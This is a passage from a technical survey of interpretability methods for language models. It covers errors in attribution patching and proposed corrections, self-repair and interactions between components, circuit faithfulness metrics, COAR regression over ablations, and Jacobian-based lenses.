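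Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, identified two other causes of false negatives, one of which is saturated attention. If only one attention score changes, the attention weight is a sigmoid of that score, which is nearly flat at both ends. At a score of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. If a patch lowers the score to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, but the gradient estimate of the fall is only 0.02. To avoid this error, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. For all the heads together, this takes less computation than two forward passes.

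The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce such cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer and helps most on single prompt pairs, because the cancellation usually depends on the prompt.

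They tested Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and counted the forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest measured effects. Attribution patching beat all the alternatives they tried, such as patching random subsets of components, and the two repairs improved it further. These tests compared rankings, though, and don't show how close the estimated effects are in size to the measured ones.

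Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a problem that arises when several positions carry the same information. The gradient with respect to the attention score aⱼ is

sⱼ × (gⱼ − Σₖ sₖgₖ)

where sⱼ is the attention weight on position j and gⱼ is the gradient with respect to that weight. If a head divides its attention equally between two positions with the same content, and both have g = 1, the gradient for either score is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. As an estimate of changing one score, zero is correct, because the attention just moves to the other position. Lowering both scores would move it somewhere else and could change the output a lot. Edin and colleagues modify the backward pass so that it no longer loses this signal.

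Other researchers changed what the method estimates or how it uses gradients. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) estimated the importance of the connections between components and removed the least important ones. Their method found circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a task, better than existing automated methods. Some variants use integrated gradients along the path between the two activations. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) describe relevance patching, which replaces the gradients with coefficients that determine how much credit each layer passes back.

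How well the basic method works still depends on the model. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered the instructions given to two robot-control models, for example by changing "left" to "right". The gradient estimates closely tracked the measured effects in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. They patched the residual stream in both models, so the size of the patched component alone can't explain the difference.

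### Measuring the error before intervening

The reliability score of Zhang and Wang compares the curvature term from Taylor's theorem, ½dᵀHd, with the gradient estimate:

reliability score = |½dᵀHd| / |gradient estimate|

Despite its name, a higher score means a less reliable estimate. For f = a² and a move from 1 to 3, the gradient estimate and the curvature term are both 4, so the score is 1 and the error is as large as the estimate. For a move from 1 to 1.2, the estimate is 0.4 and the curvature term is 0.04, so the score is 0.1.

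Computing the score requires only the product of the Hessian and d, not the whole Hessian. One backward pass gives the gradient, and a second differentiates the dot product of the gradient and d. In the example, the gradient is 2a and d is 2, so the dot product is 4a and its derivative is 4. Multiplying by d again gives 8, and half of that is the curvature term, 4. Zhang and Wang's one-step correction adds this term to the original estimate. Their multi-step version divides the change into equal parts and corrects each one.

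Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. About 16% of all estimates did, so flagged estimates were a little over twice as likely as average to have such errors. The score did much better when they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, with an AUROC above 0.97 in every model they evaluated (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

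Zhang and Wang recommend computing the score for every component and correcting only those above a threshold. They report that in GPT-2 this gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component with 28% of the computation. But the score already contains the curvature term, so once it is computed, the one-step correction takes no extra computation. The score seems more useful for choosing which components to measure directly or correct in several steps.

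### Why local curvature is the wrong quantity

A correction that uses only the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function would take less compute, but it would miss curvature from later layers. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input rises from 1 to 3 and a later layer squares its output. The neuron is linear over this range, so the correction is zero. The final output rises by 8, while the gradient estimate is 4 with or without the correction.

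In three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature. The correlation between the two was 0.04, so no constant factor could convert one into the other. Using local curvature to correct estimates for neurons produced errors above 750%, far worse than making no correction.

Zhang and Wang say this is why earlier repairs are incomplete. The comparison is a little unfair to Kramár and colleagues, who recompute the attention weights exactly and do not use a local second derivative. In Zhang and Wang's test on Pythia-410M, the error for attention heads fell from 4.4% to 2.9% with Kramár and colleagues' method, 2.6% with Edin and colleagues' method, and 1.0% with the one-step correction. For neurons, measured before their activation function, the same three methods reduced the error from 35% to 34%, 31%, and 12%, respectively.

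Where a neuron is patched affects the error about as much as the correction does. In the main experiments on Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for patches to a neuron's input and 4% for patches to its output. Patching the output skips the neuron's own nonlinearity, and the correction barely helped there.

### How much the correction helps

For a typical attention head, the correction reduced the median error from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M, from 5.1% to 1.3% in GPT-2, from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 7.4% to 0.8% in Gemma-2-2B. The largest effects are harder to estimate. The next table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. The name task is the one with John and Mary. In the year task, the model completes a sentence about a war with a year later than the year the war started.

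| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
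| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | Not run |

On the name task in Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error. The patch changes the activations so much that a correction based on the curvature at the starting point overshoots. Dividing the change into five steps removes most of the added error.

The errors that remain on factual prompts are harder to explain. Integrated gradients along one head's path must converge to the measured effect as the number of steps grows, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Yet ten steps left an error of 41% in Gemma-2-2B. On the name task in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. Either the metric changes too sharply along the path for 35 steps to capture, or the estimates differ from the reference measurements for some reason other than curvature.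 In the second case, more steps or higher derivatives would not reduce the error.

The method of Edin and colleagues did worse than plain attribution patching on the most important heads in 12 of 13 comparisons. Zhang and Wang note that it is meant to find faithful circuits, which is a different goal from estimating the effects of single heads accurately. The two goals can conflict. In the attention example above, an estimate of zero was correct for each score separately but misleading about the two together.

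### What the correction costs

At ten backward passes per head, the five-step correction and integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction did better on the other two. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B, which makes their correction look like the only practical option for large models.

But activation patching is a more relevant comparison. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten-step integrated gradients take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Patching every head gives exact measurements with 1,024 forward passes, and a forward pass takes less compute than a backward pass.

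Computing the Hessian correction separately for each component has the same problem. In a follow-up, Zhang, Wang and colleagues timed the methods on Gemma-2-9B, where each layer has 14,336 MLP neurons. Correcting 256 neurons took about 19 seconds per layer in one step and about 132 seconds in four steps. Measuring all 14,336 neurons exactly took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task. In a separate timing on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 direct measurements, partly because the measurements ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time. Patching is therefore the better way to check a few suspicious heads.

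Zhang and Wang describe a calculation that takes much less compute, using two backward passes to find every component's share at once. However, these shares include cross terms between components. For f = a₁ + a₂ + 2a₁a₂ and a move from (0,0) to (1,1), changing a₁ alone has an effect of 1, which the gradient estimate already matches. The combined calculation adds half of the interaction, which is 1, and so gives a₁ an estimate of 2. The combined calculation therefore doesn't estimate the quantity that activation patching measures unless the components hardly interact.

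### Finding the right heads

Better estimates matter most when they change which heads a researcher investigates. On the name task in GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4, which detects repeated words, has the seventh-largest measured effect (0.765). Attribution patching estimates this effect at 0.174, which ranks the head 27th. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and moves the head up to 12th. The head's reliability score is (0.404 − 0.174)/0.174 = 1.32, so a threshold of 0.3 would have flagged it.

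On the task, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest measured effects, and the correction found all 20. On the year task in GPT-2, the five-step correction raised the share of the top five heads found from 70% to 83%. It still found only 54% of the top 20, up from 49%. The correction barely changed the overall ranking of heads. In GPT-2 on the name task, the rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.568 without it and 0.567 with it.

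Zhang and Wang also tested circuits on a public benchmark that keeps the highest-scoring connections and measures how well the reduced model reproduces the original behaviour. They computed a separate correction for each connection. The five-step version beat attribution patching and integrated gradients on both benchmark measures in five of six settings. In the sixth, the name task in Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients recovered more of the behaviour, and plain attribution patching deviated least from it.

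Gradient estimates for some components hardly need correcting. Zhang and Wang patched individual features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a larger set of interpretable features, at two layers of GPT-2. The plain gradient estimates correlated with the measured effects at 0.9996 or higher. This fits Nanda's observation that small changes are the easiest to estimate, since patching a single feature usually changes the residual stream very little.

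### Errors that components and prompts share

Guided-AP, a method from Zhang and colleagues, measures a few components exactly and uses the errors it finds to correct the estimates for the rest, without computing curvature. This can only work if the errors have a pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that in GPT-2, four attention heads accounted for 80% of the total error, errors on one prompt tended to have the same sign, and each head's error tended to recur on other prompts.

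On a single prompt, Guided-AP measures a small sample of components chosen to cover the range of estimates. It then adds the median error in the sample to every estimate it hasn't checked. If the sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, it adds 0.03. Adding the mean, 0.20, would make most of the estimates worse. It uses the rest of its budget to measure the components with the largest estimates.

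Zhang and colleagues tested Guided-AP on MLP neurons in three layers of Gemma-2-9B, with a budget of 256 measurements per layer, 64 of them for the sample. Given the same running time, Guided-AP had a lower average error than checking only the largest estimates, by 17% on the name task, 20% on subject–verb agreement and 26% on factual prompts. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B.

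These percentages are reductions in an error that was already small. In a subset of the Gemma prompts, plain attribution patching's errors totaled 1.4% to 1.8% of the total measured effect, and Guided-AP lowered this to between 0.7% and 1.2%. Both Guided-AP and the simpler strategy found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. When Zhang and colleagues scored the same estimates against higher-precision measurements, the reductions in Gemma fell to between 10% and 23%.

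The sample also has to be representative. Taking the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead, and applying it to the others, raised the average error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on the name task in Gemma. The errors also don't always lean strongly one way. In about half of the prompt and layer combinations, fewer than three quarters of them had the same sign.

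### Why averaging over prompts does not remove the error

Averaging a head's estimates over many prompts cancels random errors but not consistent ones. If a head's effect is underestimated by 0.1 on every prompt, the average over a thousand prompts will still be off by 0.1. Zhang and colleagues studied all the attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and found that the errors left after averaging mostly had the same sign across heads.

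Guided-AP corrects these averages by measuring some heads on 50 calibration prompts and adding each head's mean error to its average estimate on new prompts. On factual prompts, this lowered the error of the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, with no measurements on the 100 test prompts. The calibration used 1,600 measurements for each model and task, covered only 13% to 18% of the heads, and left the estimates for the other heads unchanged. Averaging the same 1,600 measured effects gave at least 5.8 times as much error as using them to correct the estimates.

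The results were much worse on the other tasks. On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction increased the error by 52%. On subject–verb agreement, Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish an improvement in either model. A correction reduces a head's average error only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the size of that error. The calibration measures heads on prompts where their estimates are large, and their errors there may not be typical of their errors on other prompts. Zhang and colleagues think this selection bias explains the failure on the name task.

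They also project that the correction saves time only in long analyses. Where it helped, it made up for the time spent on calibration after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. In shorter analyses, that time was better spent on direct measurements. Each correction comes from prompts for one task, so a researcher would need new calibration measurements before using it on a different kind of prompt.

### What an accurate estimate for one component establishes

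Measuring every component exactly removes all the error that these methods try to reduce. The result is a list of effects, each for one component, one metric and one pair of prompts (or an average over pairs). With perfect estimates for the two heads, the researcher studying refusals would know what deleting each head alone does on the tested prompts.

Even a perfect estimate can make an important component look irrelevant. Nanda gives the example of a circuit that works if either of two components is active. Corrupting only one of them has no effect, so a gradient estimate of zero would be exactly right for each. If the circuit needs both components, restoring only one of them in a corrupted run has no effect. GPT-2 small has backup heads that partly behave like the first circuit. When a researcher removes a head that copies the right name to the output, later heads change their behaviour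 to compensate.

Averaging over a task can also hide components that matter on only some prompts. On the name task, Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that responded only to one particular name. These components had significant effects on prompts with that name but small effects on average, so a ranking over the whole task would place them low.

Correcting each head only for the curvature along its own change leaves out its cross terms with other heads. Zhang and colleagues also measured the size of these terms in Qwen3-8B on the name task. They combined each head's cross terms as the square root of their summed squares and compared the result with the head's own curvature. The combined cross terms were typically 5.8 times as large as that curvature among 32 heads, and 77 times as large among all 1,152. This ratio doesn't give the error of a joint estimate, because cross terms with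 opposite signs can cancel when many heads change together.

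## Interventions on several components at once

Zhang and colleagues warn that a circuit may not reproduce the model's behaviour even if it is built from accurate estimates of each component's effect. Joint interventions test this directly, but they mostly show whether the components' effects add up, usually on one narrow task at a time.

### Redundancy and cooperation

Nanda's circuit works if either of two components is active. It behaves like min(1, a₁ + a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the components' values and both start at 1. Removing either component leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Because the components are redundant, their single effects sum to 0 while their joint effect is 1.

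Now let the output be a₁a₂, again with both components at 1. Removing either one lowers the output by 1, so the single effects sum to 2. Removing both also lowers it by only 1, because the output is nonzero only when both components are present.

The errors swap if we start with both components at 0 and restore them. In the redundant case, restoring either component or both raises the output by 1. So if the two refusal heads from the earlier example are redundant, deleting each alone would suggest that neither matters, while restoring each alone would make both look essential.

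In real models, restoring a component and corrupting it can have effects of very different sizes. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured both effects for single heads in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 prompt pairs from the name task in which the corrupted prompts contained no repeated name. Head 9 in layer 9 copies the correct name to the output. Restoring its clean activation in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, while corrupting it in a clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294.

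Across all heads, the rankings from the two directions had a correlation of 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium the correlation was 0.15. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts in a pair differ by a single word, it was 0.996. The effect of intervening on one component therefore depends less on the state of the others when the two prompts are very similar.

### Self-repair

GPT-2 small's backup heads are an example of self-repair, in which later layers make up for a removed part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its outputs on 15 other prompts. They compared the layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with the total change in that logit.

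For most layers and prompts, the total change from removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. If the removal also disrupted later layers, the total change should be at least as large. When a middle layer was removed, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. Some later attention layers contributed more than usual, and late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less.

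Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead. They tested several model families on ordinary training text, using a million tokens for the smaller models. For each head, they averaged over the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest, and defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

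If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens, removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of the self-repair came from normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, and dividing by this smaller length amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this amplification restores very roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. They thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

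Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of it does have one. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single attribute. In each model, one or two core neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the answer. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal value (a dose of 1) to their value on the opposite statement (a dose of −1). At each step they measured how much later units contributed to the correct answer, and fitted

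contribution = constant + γ × dose

The slope γ differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 later units. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. The slope was negative for 52 units, so these units already opposed the core neurons in the intact model and opposed them less as the core signal weakened.

On this task, the straight lines are good evidence against a backup that switches on only after serious damage, which would have produced a flat response followed by a jump. The lines may not describe self-repair in general, because Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth, and the response levelled off beyond a dose of −1.

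### Linear networks can fail the test too

Even if self-repair is perfectly linear, the effects of ablating components one at a time need not sum to the effect of ablating them together. In a case like one Rushing and Nanda describe, an early head contributes 1 to a logit and a later neuron contributes −0.7 times the head's contribution, so the logit is 0.3.

- Removing the head also silences the neuron, so the logit falls by 0.3.
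- Removing the neuron alone raises the logit by 0.7.
- Removing both lowers the logit by 0.3, but the single effects sum to a rise of 0.4.

The separate effects of removing the head and the neuron don't add up to the joint effect, even though nothing in this network is curved. This is because setting the neuron to zero changes its output by 0.7 when the head is present and by nothing when the head is gone. If the researcher instead holds the neuron at −0.7 while removing the head, the logit falls by 1. Adding the rise of 0.7 from removing the neuron gives the correct joint effect, a fall of 0.3.

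Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose a test that holds the later component fixed in this way. Let Y(u, v) be the output when the earlier head is set to u and the later head to v, with 0 standing for a head's normal output. The test takes four runs and computes

Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

The interaction between two heads is zero whenever the output is a sum of their separate effects. In the name task in GPT-2 small, the later heads copy a name to the output, and the earlier heads make them pay less attention to the repeated name. In a typical run on this task, the interaction's departure from zero averaged 2.62% of the later head's usual effect, though the largest departure was 17.4%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts also found small departures in all eight prompt templates.

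For these heads, the rest of the network approximately adds the two outputs. By design, the test leaves out the earlier heads' main role, which is to change what the later heads copy. In ordinary patching, the later heads recompute their outputs, so a large interaction could still appear.

Fitting a flexible model to single patches does not replace the extra runs. Kadu and colleagues fitted cubic polynomials to the single-patch data and used them to predict the four-run quantity. The typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero.

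They also prove a limit for an idealised case in which each later output depends linearly on the earlier ones. A cubic function of two outputs has 10 coefficients, and single patches determine only 7 independent combinations of them. With five outputs, single patches determine 16 out of 56. The limit is less strict in trained models because the recorded activations scatter around the linear relation, but single patches still constrain the remaining combinations only weakly.

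### Interactions measured in a known circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions while letting later heads recompute their outputs. They used the best-known circuit for the name task, 26 heads that researchers had identified largely by hand, and replaced the activations of groups of heads with those from the corrupted prompts.

| Heads replaced | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
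| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Replacing the circuit alone and replacing the other heads alone reduced the logit difference by a total of 6.19, but replacing them together reduced it by only 3.68. Replacing every head reduced it less than replacing the circuit alone, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other heads push the output towards the correct name when the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong name once the circuit has been replaced, so replacing them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

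Pairs and small groups of heads showed both kinds of failure from the toy examples. Four heads make the name-copying heads ignore the repeated name, and they depend on nine other heads for information about where that name occurs. In all 36 pairs of one head from each group, removing either head made the other matter less, as in the product example. Head 2 of layer 10 was redundant with the main name-copying heads, and its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 after they were removed.

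Three other supposed backup heads had almost the same effect with or without the main heads, even though they copy names in a similar way. Two heads can therefore do the same job without being redundant. Scores for single heads did not distinguish these cases, and researchers had originally found the backup heads by removing whole groups of heads.

### Circuits and their faithfulness scores

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's behaviour survives, a property called faithfulness. This is a joint intervention, often on most of the network. For the name circuit, the test replaces 118 of the 144 heads, so the result can depend on many interactions that scores for single components missed.

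The result also depends on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compared two ways of ablating the rest of the model. Replacing activations with values from another prompt gave lower faithfulness than replacing them with an average, but the difference was statistically significant only for ablations of whole components. Ablating connections instead of components also changed the scores, as did changing the number of prompts used to compute the average. The paper concludes that researchers using a different method might have found a different circuit and so inferred a different algorithm.

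Zhang and Wang cite later research by Méloux and colleagues, which found that circuit searches are also unstable when prompts and method settings change. A shared benchmark, such as the one Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, lets researchers compare circuit-finding methods under the same conditions. But a circuit that scores well under one kind of ablation may still score badly under another.

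Benchmarks can also be too easy if they use artificial models. Some use models built with Tracr, which compiles a short program into transformer weights, so that the correct circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 such programs and found essentially no interaction between any component and the rest of the model in 99 of them. In these models, the effects of intervening on single components are much more likely to add up to the joint effect than in a trained network, so success on them is weak evidence that a method can handle redundancy or cooperation between components.

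### Linear models of many ablations

Measuring every combination takes three ablated runs for two components, but 1,023 for ten. Fewer runs are needed if we treat components as LIME treats words, and fit a linear model to a random sample of combinations. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduced such a method, called COAR. For one input, COAR removes a fixed fraction of the components at random in each of many thousands of runs. It then fits a regression that predicts the output as a constant plus the weights of the components left in place.

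Here a component is a small part of the network, such as a convolution filter or one or more rows of a weight matrix. Removing a component means setting its weights to zero. Shah and colleagues tested the predictions on new random combinations of components.

| Model and data | Components | Fraction removed for fitting | Average correlation with measured outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images | 2,306 | 10% | 0.74 at 10%, 0.70 at 12.5%, 0.68 at 15% |
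| ResNet-50, ImageNet photos | 22,720 | 5% | 0.65 at 5% |
| GPT-2, children's stories | 64,512 | 2.5% | 0.89 at 1%, 0.85 at 2.5%, 0.83 at 5% |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 | 2.5% | 0.66 at 1%, 0.66 at 2.5%, 0.58 at 5% |

At the 2.5% setting, each run on GPT-2 removes about 1,600 components, so a correlation of 0.85 is impressive for a model with no interaction terms. On ResNet-50, summing the effects of single ablations gave a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.65 for COAR.

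### Why regression can succeed where single effects fail

Unlike a single ablation, which measures a component's effect when everything else is intact, the regression measures the component's average effect when many others are already missing. This is the situation the regression has to predict.

Suppose that 500 of a model's 1,000 components back one another up. Removing one alone has no effect, but each pair among the removed components lowers the output by 1. Removing 50 random components takes out about 25 of the 500, which make 25 × 24/2 = 300 pairs, so the output falls by 300. If the sample contains 24 or 26 of them, the output falls by 276 or 325. Within this range, removing one more of them lowers the output by about 25, and a linear model with that weight predicts the differences between samples very well. Adding up the effects of single ablations always predicts no change in the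 output.

The weights describe the model only near the fraction of components removed when they were fitted. If the researcher removes 100 components instead, about 50 of the 500 disappear, and each additional one adds about 50 to the damage. The old weights would still predict which samples do more damage, but the predicted differences would be half the right size. The correlation would stay high because it ignores this error in scale. Shah and colleagues found a similar dependence on ResNet-50, where weights fitted with 5% of components removed did better for small fractions, and weights fitted with 10% removed did better for large ones.

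This largely explains why COAR succeeded despite the failures in the name circuit. COAR's tests removed at most about 15% of components, chosen at random, so most sets of closely related components lost only a few members. Researchers testing the name circuit replace 82% of the heads, which they choose because those heads play a different role from the ones they keep. A good fit to random ablations gives little reason to trust a prediction about such a large, deliberately chosen set.

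Removing a deliberately chosen set of components sometimes has the intended effect. Shah and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which many pictures of aeroplanes contained a small blue square, and the classifier learned to label other images with the square as aeroplanes. They used COAR weights from ten pairs of images, with and without the square, to choose 25 filters to remove. Removing them raised accuracy on test images with the square from 37% to 84% and changed accuracy on images without it by no more than 1%.

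The edit was chosen from a few images and worked on many others, so the effects of these filters also carried over between inputs to a useful degree. But COAR fits a separate set of weights to every input, using 50,000 to 200,000 ablated runs in the experiments above. Shah and colleagues chose the filters by comparing each component's average weight on the two groups of images, accounting for how much the weights varied within each group.

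## Local maps averaged over many prompts

Shah and colleagues averaged fitted weights, while other researchers average Jacobians, which is the most direct way to combine local linear maps into one map for many prompts. These averages mainly test whether local effects add up across inputs. When researchers use them to make large changes, they also test whether slopes that describe tiny changes still hold over larger distances.

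### Relation decoding

In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues applied this idea to factual relations. They wanted a map from a language model's representation of a subject to its representation of an attribute. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues write in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the average Jacobian over a handful of examples approximated the model's own mapping well. For example, the map for "plays instrument" produces "trumpet" from "Miles Davis".

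If s is the subject's vector and o(s) the attribute's vector, averaging the tangents at the examples gives an affine map:

o(s) ≈ Ws + b

Here W is the average of the Jacobians J at the examples, and b is the average of o(s) − Js. If the relation is curved, the map Ws + b can be wrong even at the examples used to build it. Suppose o(s) = s², with examples at s = 1 and s = 3. The slopes are 2 and 6, so W = 4 and b = −5. The map gives −1 and 7, where the true values are 1 and 9.

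Hernandez and colleagues found that the approximation worked for some relations but not for others, including some for which the model's answers were correct. A model can therefore produce correct answers for a relation without applying anything like one linear map to all the relation's subjects.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, replaced the map for one relation with a map for everything the model might say. Their Jacobian lens has one matrix for each layer ℓ:

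J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at position t′. The average covers every position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each, drawn from a mix similar to the model's training data. Each sequence contains 8,256 such pairs, so the average covers about 8 million Jacobians. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main test model, the calculation stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the results noisier.

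To read an activation h, they skip all the later layers and apply this matrix instead:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓh))

The function norm is the model's final normalisation, W_U is the matrix that converts the final residual stream into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

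*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for a single token's score. Normalisation divides every token's score by the same number, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Without it, the score is the dot product of h with a fixed vector for that token, which Gurnee and colleagues call a lens vector. At a given layer, the lens therefore ranks tokens using the same linear functions of h on every prompt. This makes it a global linear account, but doesn't establish what it describes accurately.

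### What averaging keeps and what it removes

Anthropic published several outside reviews of the method as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). An example of factual recall from one reviewer, Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, helps explain the purpose of averaging. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" and "Chicago" before the rest of the text determines which is needed. One sentence may continue with Jordan's sport, while another may mention a stadium. The "basketball" direction has different effects in these contexts, but in many of them it makes the model more likely to say "basketball" at some point. Averaging is meant to keep this shared tendency and remove the effects particular to one sentence.

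*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) states that, among all small changes of a given length, a change along a token's lens vector raises that token's score the most on average across contexts. Averaging preserves this property exactly because a change's dot product with the average gradient equals the average of its dot products with the individual gradients. But this change can still lower the score in a particular context, because effects of opposite sign partly cancel in the average.

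Ostrow and colleagues show which directions survive. The average Jacobian stretches a direction by the product of three numbers:

stretch = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

Magnitude is the average size of the direction's effect. Lag coherence measures how consistently the effect points the same way at successive later positions, and context coherence measures how consistently it does so across contexts. A direction with a magnitude of 10 and coherences of 0.5 and 0.2 has a score of 1, the product of the three. A direction with a magnitude of 2 and two coherences of 0.9 scores 1.62, so the lens ranks it higher even though its average effect is a fifth as large. The lens therefore favours concepts that the model treats consistently, and it can miss a direction whose effect is large but depends on the context.

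They tested this on a small transformer that had to predict sequences generated from three hidden states, each with two possible values. The sequence showed each state either correctly or reversed, and a key in the preceding token indicated which. One state was never reversed, one was reversed an eighth of the time, and one half the time. The last case corresponds to the s·x example, now in a trained network. In an ideal predictor, the three context coherences would be 1, 0.75 and 0.

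The lens ranked the three states in this order in the transformer too, but the state that was reversed half the time had a context coherence well above 0. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to process information in ways that don't depend on context. If so, averaging would lose less in practice than the theory predicts, although this evidence comes from a two-layer network on an artificial task.

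In four open-weight language models, the lens's leading directions were more coherent than random directions on held-out text. However, the average Jacobian's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions, differed considerably from those of the individual Jacobians. The lens can therefore find directions that work in many contexts without accurately describing the model's response in any one of them.

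### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final normalisation and W_U directly to an intermediate activation. This amounts to setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix, as if the later layers did nothing. It works well near the output and less well in earlier layers. The tuned lens, from 2023, fits an affine map for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

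One of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts requires the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. They number layers from 0 to 100 by percentage of depth. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but before layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, skipping the intermediate step.

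They then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with an intermediate concept they knew in advance. The sets covered word associations, two-step facts, translation, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The Jacobian lens was best at finding the concept on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for associations and two-step facts and larger for the other four. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing for associations and rhymes.

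When the goal was to predict the model's next token, the order changed. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. This may be partly because the Jacobian lens multiplies the whole activation by slopes meant for small changes, and leaves out the offset b that a full average tangent would include. Gurnee and colleagues don't consider the poor predictions a defect, because they want to see what the model is representing partway through. But the predictions do show that J_ℓ is a poor replacement for the later layers, even though the readout formula uses it as one.

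### Small effects or regression?

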